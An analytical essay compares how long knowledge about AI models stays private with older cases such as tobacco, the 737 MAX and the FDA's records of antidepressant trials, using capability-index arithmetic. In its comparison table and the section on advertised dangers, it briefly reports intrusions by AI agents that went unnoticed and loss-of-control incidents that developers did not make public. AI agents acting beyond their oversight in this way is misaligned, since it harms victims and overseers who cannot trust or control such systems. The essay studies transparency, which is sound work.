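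Turner and colleagues took the FDA's verdict on each trial from the agency's reviews. A trial was positive if the drug beat the placebo on the planned main outcome by more than chance would easily explain. Few articles identified a main outcome, so they used whichever comparison the article reported first. That method involves some judgement, but the first comparison is probably close to what a busy reader would remember.

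| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| **Total** | **74** | **40** | **11** | **23** |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, seemed positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Of the 36 trials with unfavourable or questionable results, 22 had no article and 11 had a misleading one. Nine of those 11 articles left out the disappointing result on the planned outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result.

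Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them, so their study does not show that the drug companies were solely responsible. They also left out articles that covered several trials, so some of the 23 "missing" trials had probably been published in some form.

### How much better the drugs looked

The share of positive trials doesn't show how well a drug works. For that, Turner and colleagues used a standard measure of effect size, Hedges's g:

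g = (average result on the drug − average result on the placebo) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much patients' results vary, and a g of 0.5 means that the drug changed the average patient's result by half a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

The average effect size (Hedges's g) was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, so the drugs looked 32% more effective in the journals than they were. If patients' results follow a bell curve, the average patient on the drug did better than about 62% of those on the placebo by the FDA's figure, and 66% by the journals' figure. Neither effect is impressive. Each of the 12 drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials, so doctors who relied on the journals overestimated the benefit of drugs that did work.

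Another of their figures lets us divide the inflation roughly between its two causes. The average effect was 0.37 when calculated from the FDA's numbers for only the trials that had reached a journal. Leaving out trials accounts for about 0.06 of the difference, and larger effects reported in the articles account for the other 0.04. Prozac had no unpublished trials, yet its effect was 14% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

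The companies and the FDA knew the full results throughout. The FDA approved Prozac in December 1987, about 20 years before anyone published this comparison.

### Vilazodone as an example

The clearest single case comes from a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. Vilazodone, sold as Viibryd, won approval in January 2011. Its file at the FDA contained seven trials:

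- two positive trials with 877 patients, both of which reached a journal;
- five negative trials with 2,050 patients, none of which did.

Every vilazodone trial in the journals was reported as a success, but the FDA's files showed that the drug had failed in five of seven trials. Those five included 70% of the patients. A review article that drew on the FDA's documents called them "astonishingly unfavorable".

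The effect was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files. The second figure covers six trials, because Turner and colleagues left out one of the failures, which had tested unsuitable doses. If the six had counted equally and the two published ones averaged 0.28, the other four must have averaged 0.10:

(2 × 0.28 + 4 × 0.10) / 6 = 0.16

In the real calculation larger trials count for more, so 0.10 is only approximate.

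The company has a partial defence. Both successful trials used 40 mg, while most of the failed ones tested other doses, many of them lower. A company may reasonably run several trials to find the right dose, and a doctor who prescribes 40 mg might care most about the trials of that dose. When Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation almost disappeared. But that was nearly inevitable, because the restriction left no unpublished vilazodone trial to compare. The FDA bases its approval of a dose partly on whether it succeeded in trials, so counting only approved doses favours successful trials. Doctors would also have wanted to know about the failures at lower doses, if only to avoid prescribing those doses.

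### Whether the gap shrank

The follow-up covered vilazodone and three other antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive according to the FDA | 51% | 50% |
| Apparently positive in the journals | 94% | About 70% |
| Unfavourable trials that an article reported as unfavourable | 11% | 47% |
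| Effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 32% | 21% |

(The 11% is 4 of 37 trials. The 2008 study had counted 3 of 36, or 8%.)

The gap shrank by every measure in the table but did not close. Of the 15 negative trials, seven appeared in articles that gave the negative result, six did not appear at all, and two appeared together in an article that made them look like a success. That article combined the two trials, both of desvenlafaxine, and did not use the planned method of dealing with patients who had dropped out. With the planned method, the combined effect would have been 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28, which includes no effect. The article gave the separate results only from the fifth page of its results section onwards.

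All eight badly reported trials tested vilazodone or desvenlafaxine, and none tested the other two drugs, both approved in 2013. Reporting may be steadily improving, or the difference may reflect the habits of a few companies, since a company that hides one trial of a drug is likely to hide others. With only four drugs, it is hard to tell.

### Public registers and compulsory results

According to *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence*, researchers had proposed fixing this as early as 1986 by requiring investigators to enter every trial in a public register before it starts. Outsiders can then see when a trial's results are missing, and can check whether an article reports the outcome the investigators planned to measure.

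The United States made trial registration a legal requirement in 1997 and opened a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Companies often ignored the requirement. Turner's 2004 article cites a study that found only 48% of 127 eligible cancer trials sponsored by drug companies in the register. In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it was hiding data on the effectiveness and safety of antidepressants in children. Later that year, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that had registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% in five months in 2005. Companies want their successful trials in good journals, and they can't know beforehand which trials will succeed, so they have to register them all.

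In 2007 Congress also required trials to report their results. Results from most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage must now be posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) explains that each entry must include the main and secondary outcomes and any harmful events. Results can therefore become public even if no journal publishes them.

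The newer antidepressants offer a little evidence that registration helps. The 2022 study lists a public registration number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 were published in journals, though two of them appeared in the misleading desvenlafaxine article. Six of the eight trials without a number were never published in a journal. This doesn't prove that registration made the difference, because the trials without a number may be older. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement without them.

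*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found a similar pattern in a broader set of trials, those behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs from 2005 to 2014. All of the trials covered by the 2007 law had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov, compared with 10% of those it did not cover. Before the law, 17 of 29 trials with unfavourable results went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of six after it.

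### Trials that still go unreported

Companies seeking approval know that the FDA is watching them, and other trial sponsors comply less often with the rules on posting results. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to post results had not posted any. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Some surely do, but the 29.6% figure doesn't show how many, because outsiders can't see the missing results. Some of the trials had public funding, and their investigators may have been slow or short of staff rather than dishonest.

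Universities have the same problem. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials and found that 19% had reported no results in any form five years after completion. 46% had posted a summary on ClinicalTrials.gov, compared with 77% in an earlier study of trials that were legally required to post one. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the requirement seems to help even when nobody enforces it.

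The FDA has rarely enforced the requirement to report trial results. According to the FDA, anyone who fails to correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice can be fined up to $10,000 a day. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counted 232 preliminary warnings in 13 years. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*, reported that the agency sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex. The 2022 study estimated that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines.

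Posting results also doesn't guarantee that the published article agrees with them. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, checked late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them. The share with a discrepancy that would mislead a doctor is presumably smaller. Turner and colleagues favour a more radical change called Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. Editors then can't select studies for their positive results, and authors have no reason to withhold negative ones. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, but few of the major medical ones did.

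### Why this gap could be measured at all

Nobody could have calculated the 32% from the journals alone. One way statisticians look for missing trials is to plot each trial's effect against its size. Small trials vary most, so if the unfavourable ones are missing, the remaining small trials will look suspiciously good. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* drew such plots from the published data on Turner's 12 drugs, and none showed this pattern, even though almost a third of the trials were missing.

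Turner and colleagues could measure the gap because the FDA, which had no drug to sell, had a complete record of the trials. It knew about each trial before the result came in and saw the result whether or not it was favorable. Without such a record, researchers can show that a company hid particular findings, as lawyers did with the tobacco documents, but they can't work out what share it hid. AI developers also choose which of their tests to publish, and no outside body has the full list.

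Even the FDA's record is complete only for some purposes. Turner and colleagues measured how well the drugs worked, but not how much harm they did. In separate research, they found that articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious side effects incompletely. They also worked from the FDA's approval files, which leave out drugs that never reached the market. The agency has begun to open more of its records, and in July 2025 it published more than 200 of its rejection letters, some for drugs it later approved. An analyst quoted in BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* said that companies could no longer easily misrepresent why the FDA had rejected a drug, because anyone could now read the letter.

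## How the AI gap differs from the others, and what speed does to it

The table compares the AI cases with the older ones. Each duration runs from when someone first had the knowledge until the public got it or, for the 737 MAX, until pilots got it.

| Case | Who held the knowledge | How well they understood it | Could outsiders test the product? | How long the gap lasted | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
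| Unreleased AI models | Developer staff and chosen partners | Partly | Only by invitation | Up to 3 months to hear of a model; 3 months or more to use one | Announcements, a leak, releases |
| Abilities of the next model | Nobody | Poorly | No | Until someone finds the ability | Testing and use |
| Intrusions by AI agents | Developers, in records they hadn't read | Poorly at first | No | 5 days to as much as 5 months | Victims, record searches, the press |
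| How developers make their models | Developers | Well | The model, but not its training | Still open | Researchers' requests, in part |
| Dangers that employees warn of | Some developer staff | Uncertain | No | Still open | Letters, resignations and laws, in part |
| What current AI can do | Heavy users and specialists | Fairly well | Yes | About 2 years for some people | Better default models, in part |
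| Smoking and cancer | Company scientists and executives | Well | Yes | 41 years | A leak and lawsuits |
| Oil and global warming | Exxon's scientists and managers | As well as other scientists | Yes | 38 years | Journalists |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Employees in separate groups | Poorly as a whole | Pilots could fly it but not inspect the software | 17 months of airline flights | A crash |
| Antidepressants | Drug companies and the FDA | Well | Only with large trials | About 20 years | Researchers who read the FDA's files |

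The AI gaps look short partly because the industry is young, and ChatGPT hasn't existed long enough for anyone to have kept a secret about it for 40 years. Several of the gaps also haven't closed yet, and no one knows how long they will last. Their short durations are therefore poor evidence that AI developers are more open than cigarette companies were.

The AI gap is a special case only if it differs from the gaps in other industries in something besides age. Some of the differences people usually propose are inconsistent with the table.

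### Builders who can't list what they built

AI developers do not know everything their models can do. Boeing's engineers also misunderstood MCAS, and drug companies often discover side effects after a drug goes on sale. But Boeing had decided what MCAS was for and how far it could move the stabilizer, so a patient investigator could have assembled a full description from the company's documents. No such documents exist for an AI model, because nobody chose most of its abilities in advance. A drug company also starts with a disease and tests the drug against it, whereas people can use an AI model for almost anything that involves text or code.

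AI developers also have less time to learn about each product before the next one arrives. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average. At that pace, 12 models take about 20 months, while the FDA approved the 12 antidepressants in Turner's first study over 17 years.

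This distinction holds, although it is one of degree.

### Companies that advertise the danger

Cigarette and oil companies told the public that the danger was unproven, and Boeing made MCAS sound familiar. AI developers sometimes publicize the danger instead. Anthropic, for example, announced that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Such a warning can be honest and also profitable, which puts AI developers in a position similar to that of arms manufacturers but unlike that of the older companies in the table.

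Outside tests suggest that the warning about Mythos was broadly right, whatever the motive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ran its own tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute has seen.

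Developers have been slower to publicise their failures of supervision than their models' dangerous abilities. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had made public only a minority of the loss-of-control incidents it had reported to investigators. Failing to notice what its agents are doing makes a company look careless, whereas a dangerous ability makes its product look powerful. Outsiders can therefore expect to hear about strong models fairly early and about weak monitoring rather late. None of the older cases has this pattern, so the AI gap still differs from them.

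### Outside testers and regulators' records

Another suggested difference, that millions of people can examine an AI model once it is public, does not hold up as stated. Millions of people also smoked or took antidepressants, but using a product doesn't reveal a harm that takes decades to appear or one that shows up only in a comparison of large groups.

It is true, more narrowly, that outsiders can run controlled experiments on a released model very cheaply. In one of AISI's tests, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. One run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek. AISI ran each model ten times. By contrast, the 74 antidepressant trials needed more than 12,000 patients. But outsiders could not have run such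 a test on the models involved in the worst gaps, which were unreleased or in use inside the developer.

No regulator has a complete record of the AI companies' tests, which was also true in most of the older cases. No regulator had the tobacco and oil companies' research, and the FAA never received Boeing's slow simulator test. The drug industry is the exception, because the FDA had a complete record of the companies' antidepressant tests.

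### How other hazardous industries treat a product before sale

AI does look unusual beside some industries that are not in the table. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked whether American regulators oversee dangerous products that a company uses but has not yet sold. They reviewed seven kinds of product, including experimental aircraft and research reactors. They then concentrated on three whose accidents could, like those they fear from AI, spread quickly and widely, do great harm and be hard to undo:

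- **Dangerous microbes and toxins.** Nobody may even possess the listed ones, such as the Ebola virus, without a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services. Applicants must submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the Attorney General assesses whether they are a security risk.
- **New chemicals.** A company doing research must assess the health risks and warn anyone who may come into contact with the substance. Before it supplies a few customers as a market test, it must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the test poses no unreasonable risk. It must also state the largest quantity it will make and the largest number of people it will expose.
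- **New pesticides.** A company needs an EPA permit to test an unregistered pesticide, and has to submit the results of earlier tests on its toxicity and environmental effects.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that the governance of internal AI use "appears absent". California has since required confidential quarterly summaries, but officials receive these summaries after a company has started to use a model, whereas the EPA sees the evidence on a pesticide before the test begins.

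Stix and colleagues looked closely only at cases where regulators already oversee how a product is used before it is sold, so they can't show that most dangerous industries have such rules. They do show that these rules are workable, though lawmakers have not gone as far with AI.

The chemical rules also address when research turns into use, which the American AI laws leave open. A company gets the lighter treatment only if it makes no more of the substance than research reasonably requires and doesn't put it to any other commercial use. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could experiment freely with a new model but would have to notify a regulator once the model was writing code for the company's products. The limit on quantity is harder to copy, because a model can't be weighed like a chemical and a developer can run one copy of it or thousands. A regulator would have to count something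 like computing power or the number of users instead.

Stix and colleagues recommend much milder measures than the rules they admire. A team inside the company would test each highly capable model before staff used it, and a board, preferably of outside experts, would decide whether staff could use it. Selected officials would receive a system card in advance. Companies would set all this up themselves, and the stricter measures would apply only once certain warning signs appeared. Stix and colleagues say this keeps the scheme flexible. They leave compulsory rules for AI companies, like the permits required of pesticide companies, outside the report's scope.

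### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Some findings about AI would help an attacker, whereas nobody could have used R. J. Reynolds's review of the cancer studies to hurt anyone. Even publishing a security fix can help an attacker who has a good enough model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, gives an example from October 2026. Firefox's makers publish security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

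This sets AI apart from the cases in the table, though not from research on dangerous microbes. It justifies less secrecy than a company might want. A developer can announce that its model finds flaws in browsers without publishing the flaws, and OpenAI could have told Australia about the Medicare break-in without explaining publicly how to repeat it. But readers of a redacted page can't tell whether the missing paragraph was dangerous or merely embarrassing, which is another reason to let an independent auditor read the original.

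### A product that helps to build its successor

Unlike a cigarette, an unreleased AI model can help to build the model that will replace it. Stix and colleagues describe AI researchers as the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. If a model can do part of the researchers' work, the leading company can use it to get further ahead, and may prefer to keep its best model to itself rather than sell access to it.

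Chipmakers have long designed new chips on computers that contain their old ones, so this sort of loop isn't entirely new. But they sold the old chips to everyone, including rivals, while a developer that keeps a model to itself gets the benefit alone.

This is probably the most important difference, because it changes what a company gains from secrecy. Tobacco companies hid research to protect sales of a product they already had. An AI developer that holds back a model might also get its next product sooner. Even METR and Anthropic are uncertain how large the effect is.

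### Hidden capability as rate times lead

The faster models improve, the more ability a delay of a given length hides, as the earlier calculation for Anthropic showed with a hypothetical index. On a real index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It later estimated a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models.

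The formula is still the points gained per year times the lead time in years, if the unreleased model is on the same trend as the public ones. The table applies it to four lead times, and the last column shows what would happen if progress doubled again.

| Lead time | At 8 points a year | At 15 points a year | At 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 114 days | 2.5 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
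| 218 days | 4.8 | 9.0 | 17.9 |
| 10 months | 6.7 | 12.5 | 25.0 |

At 15 points a year, a six-week lead amounts to about 1.7 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical score, often two or three points in either direction. A ten-month lead amounts to about 12.5 points, roughly the difference between o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released a year apart.

According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which puts the delay until Fable 5 at 114 days, and they treat this as a sign that companies don't wait longer than they used to. But a shorter delay doesn't have to mean a smaller gap if models improve faster. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4's 218 days at the old rate of progress come to 4.8 points, and Fable's 114 days at the new rate come to 4.7, so the public was about as far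 behind both times. The near-perfect match is a coincidence, since the Mythos date is a guess and Epoch AI warns that its index is unreliable before 2023.

Actual scores allow a rough check of the formula. In early March, when Anthropic's staff probably began to use Mythos Preview, the best public model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6. Fable 5 scored 162.5 when it came out in June. If Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5, the staff were 3.9 points ahead of the public. The formula gives 3.75 points for three months. The scores are too uncertain for us to expect such a close match.

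The formula assumes steady progress, so it can be badly wrong for a specific ability. If a model is J months ahead of the trend when its developer announces it, and staff had it L months before that, then staff were L + J months ahead of the public trend when they first got it. For Mythos Preview's hacking ability, L was about one and J about seven, so staff had a lead of about eight months' progress, whereas the simple formula gives a lead of one month.

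The rate also differs between companies. On Epoch's scale, Anthropic's public models gained about 14 points a year between Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, then about 23 a year up to Fable 5. That is 1.7 times as fast, close to the 1.9 that METR found with unreleased models included. Part of the speedup was catching up, since Opus 4.5 was three points behind Google's best model when it came out. The result also depends on the end point chosen, because Opus 5 scored slightly lower than Fable 5 in July. But if 23 is roughly right, six weeks of progress at Anthropic comes to 2.6 points rather than 1.7.

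### How quickly a survey goes out of date

The public's knowledge of AI also goes out of date as the technology improves. Pew surveyed American adults in August 2024, when the best public model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stanford HAI used the results in its AI Index in April 2026. By then the best score among public models had risen from 130 to 158.6, more than twice the difference a ten-month lead makes.

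The technology changed even during Pew's fieldwork. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September, when Pew had finished surveying the public but not the experts. The better of the two scored 136.6 on Epoch's scale. Some experts may therefore have had a stronger kind of model in mind than any the public could have tried before answering.

Time horizons grew even more. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's older data, lists a 50% horizon of 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, about seven times as long. By April 2026, the horizon would have been around 5 hours if it doubled every seven months, or around 9 hours if it doubled every four. That would mean the best models could do tasks roughly 16 to 29 times as long as when Pew asked the public about AI.

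These multiples are very uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) concludes that the choice of tasks has a very large effect, and that most reasonable changes to the method lower the recent 50% estimates. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and the results were generally within the old margins of error. The horizon grew several-fold on any reasonable reading.

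Some answers go out of date more slowly than this. Someone who wanted stricter regulation in 2024 may still want it for the same reasons. But a 2024 opinion on whether AI diagnoses illness better than doctors was about that year's models and may not apply to current ones.

Newer polls suggest that people use AI more without thinking much better of it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. In 2024, a third had ever used one, though Pew has since changed the wording of the question. Pew's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64%. The public's view of what AI can do has hardly changed, while AI's test scores have risen quickly. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does better than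 people had increased for only one task, helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

This doesn't show that the gap between experts and the public has widened. The Next Web claimed it had in the headline *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026). But Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that the comparison draws on Pew's 2024 survey, and a single survey can't show a change. If 39% of experts still expected fewer jobs, the gap on that question would have grown from 25 points to 32. But the experts have watched the same two years of progress and may have changed their minds too.

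### What keeps the gap small

Frequent releases keep anyone who always uses the newest model closer to what the company could release. With 51 days between releases, that person falls at most about 2 points behind, as long as the company holds nothing back. Cloutier and colleagues report an average of 213 days between releases in the period before reasoning models, which at 8 points a year allows a gap of almost 5 points.

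Open-weight models also limit how long an ability stays exclusive to a few companies. To measure their lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from January to May 2026 and found the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study. This test favors open-weight models, because it counts a model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in only 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If the open-weight model must score higher than the older leader, the lag is six months. The six-month figure fits the rest of the data better, since Epoch puts the average difference in scores at 8 points, a gain that takes a little over six months at the current rate.

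Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about open-weight models. They find that the time open-weight models take to match the first closed model of each era has roughly halved from one era to the next, most recently from 8.5 months to 4.8. But this trend rests on only three eras and a hand-picked set of models and tests, so the evidence for it is weak. They admit that for daily work they prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that may beat it on their benchmarks. A likely reason, according to Epoch, is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests.

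Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking vary. In July AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February in hacking but only one from December overall. Epoch found a longer lag in hacking than overall, whereas CAISI found a shorter one, so it isn't clear that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general.

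All these lags are measured from the best public model. If developer staff are three months ahead of that model and open-weight models are six months behind it, the gap between staff and open-weight models is nine months, or about 11 points.

### Who is falling behind

But three things widen the gap. Developers have withheld some of their strongest models, which increases their lead. They also increasingly use AI for their own research, which speeds up progress. And the tests that outsiders rely on go out of date, which makes the lead and the progress harder for anyone to notice. Cloutier and colleagues describe how each benchmark is useful until developers improve their models on it so much that it no longer distinguishes between them, and everyone moves on to another. This happens sooner when models improve faster.

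On present evidence, these forces don't affect everyone equally. Professionals who pay for the newest models have probably gained, because they get improvements sooner than they did in 2023 and can judge the results for themselves. They still know little about what developers are holding back.

Outside researchers can now test released models cheaply and inspect open-weight ones that are only months behind. But they can see the best internal models only by invitation, and those models have probably pulled further ahead since spring. For these researchers, the forces widening the gap are somewhat stronger at the moment than those narrowing it, though GPT-4's example suggests that the gap is no larger than it was in early 2023.

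Once an open-weight model can do what previously only closed models could, attackers can use it without the developer's safeguards. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A shorter lag narrows the knowledge gap for researchers but gives a hospital less time to fix its software. The hospital benefits from the lag only if someone there has access to the best closed models or hears from someone who does.

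The general public is falling behind fastest, and company secrecy explains only a small part of the gap. A company's three-month lead over what it has released amounts to about 4 points. Someone whose idea of AI dates from August 2024 was almost 29 points behind the best public model by April 2026. At the current rate, that person falls another point behind every three or four weeks.
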